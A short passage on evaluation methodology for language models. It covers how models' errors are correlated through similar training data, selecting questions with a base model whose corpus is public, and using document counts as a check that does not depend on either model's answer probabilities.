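Real models' errors aren't independent, because most models learn from similar web pages with similar methods. A shared preference for common words or for "yes" would skew both models' answers. It is probably best to choose the questions with a base model whose corpus is public, fix the list, and then test the label-free method on a model from another family. The document counts in step 4 provide a check that doesn't depend on either model's answer probabilities, as long as the person or other model classifying the documents records what each page asserts, not whether it is right.
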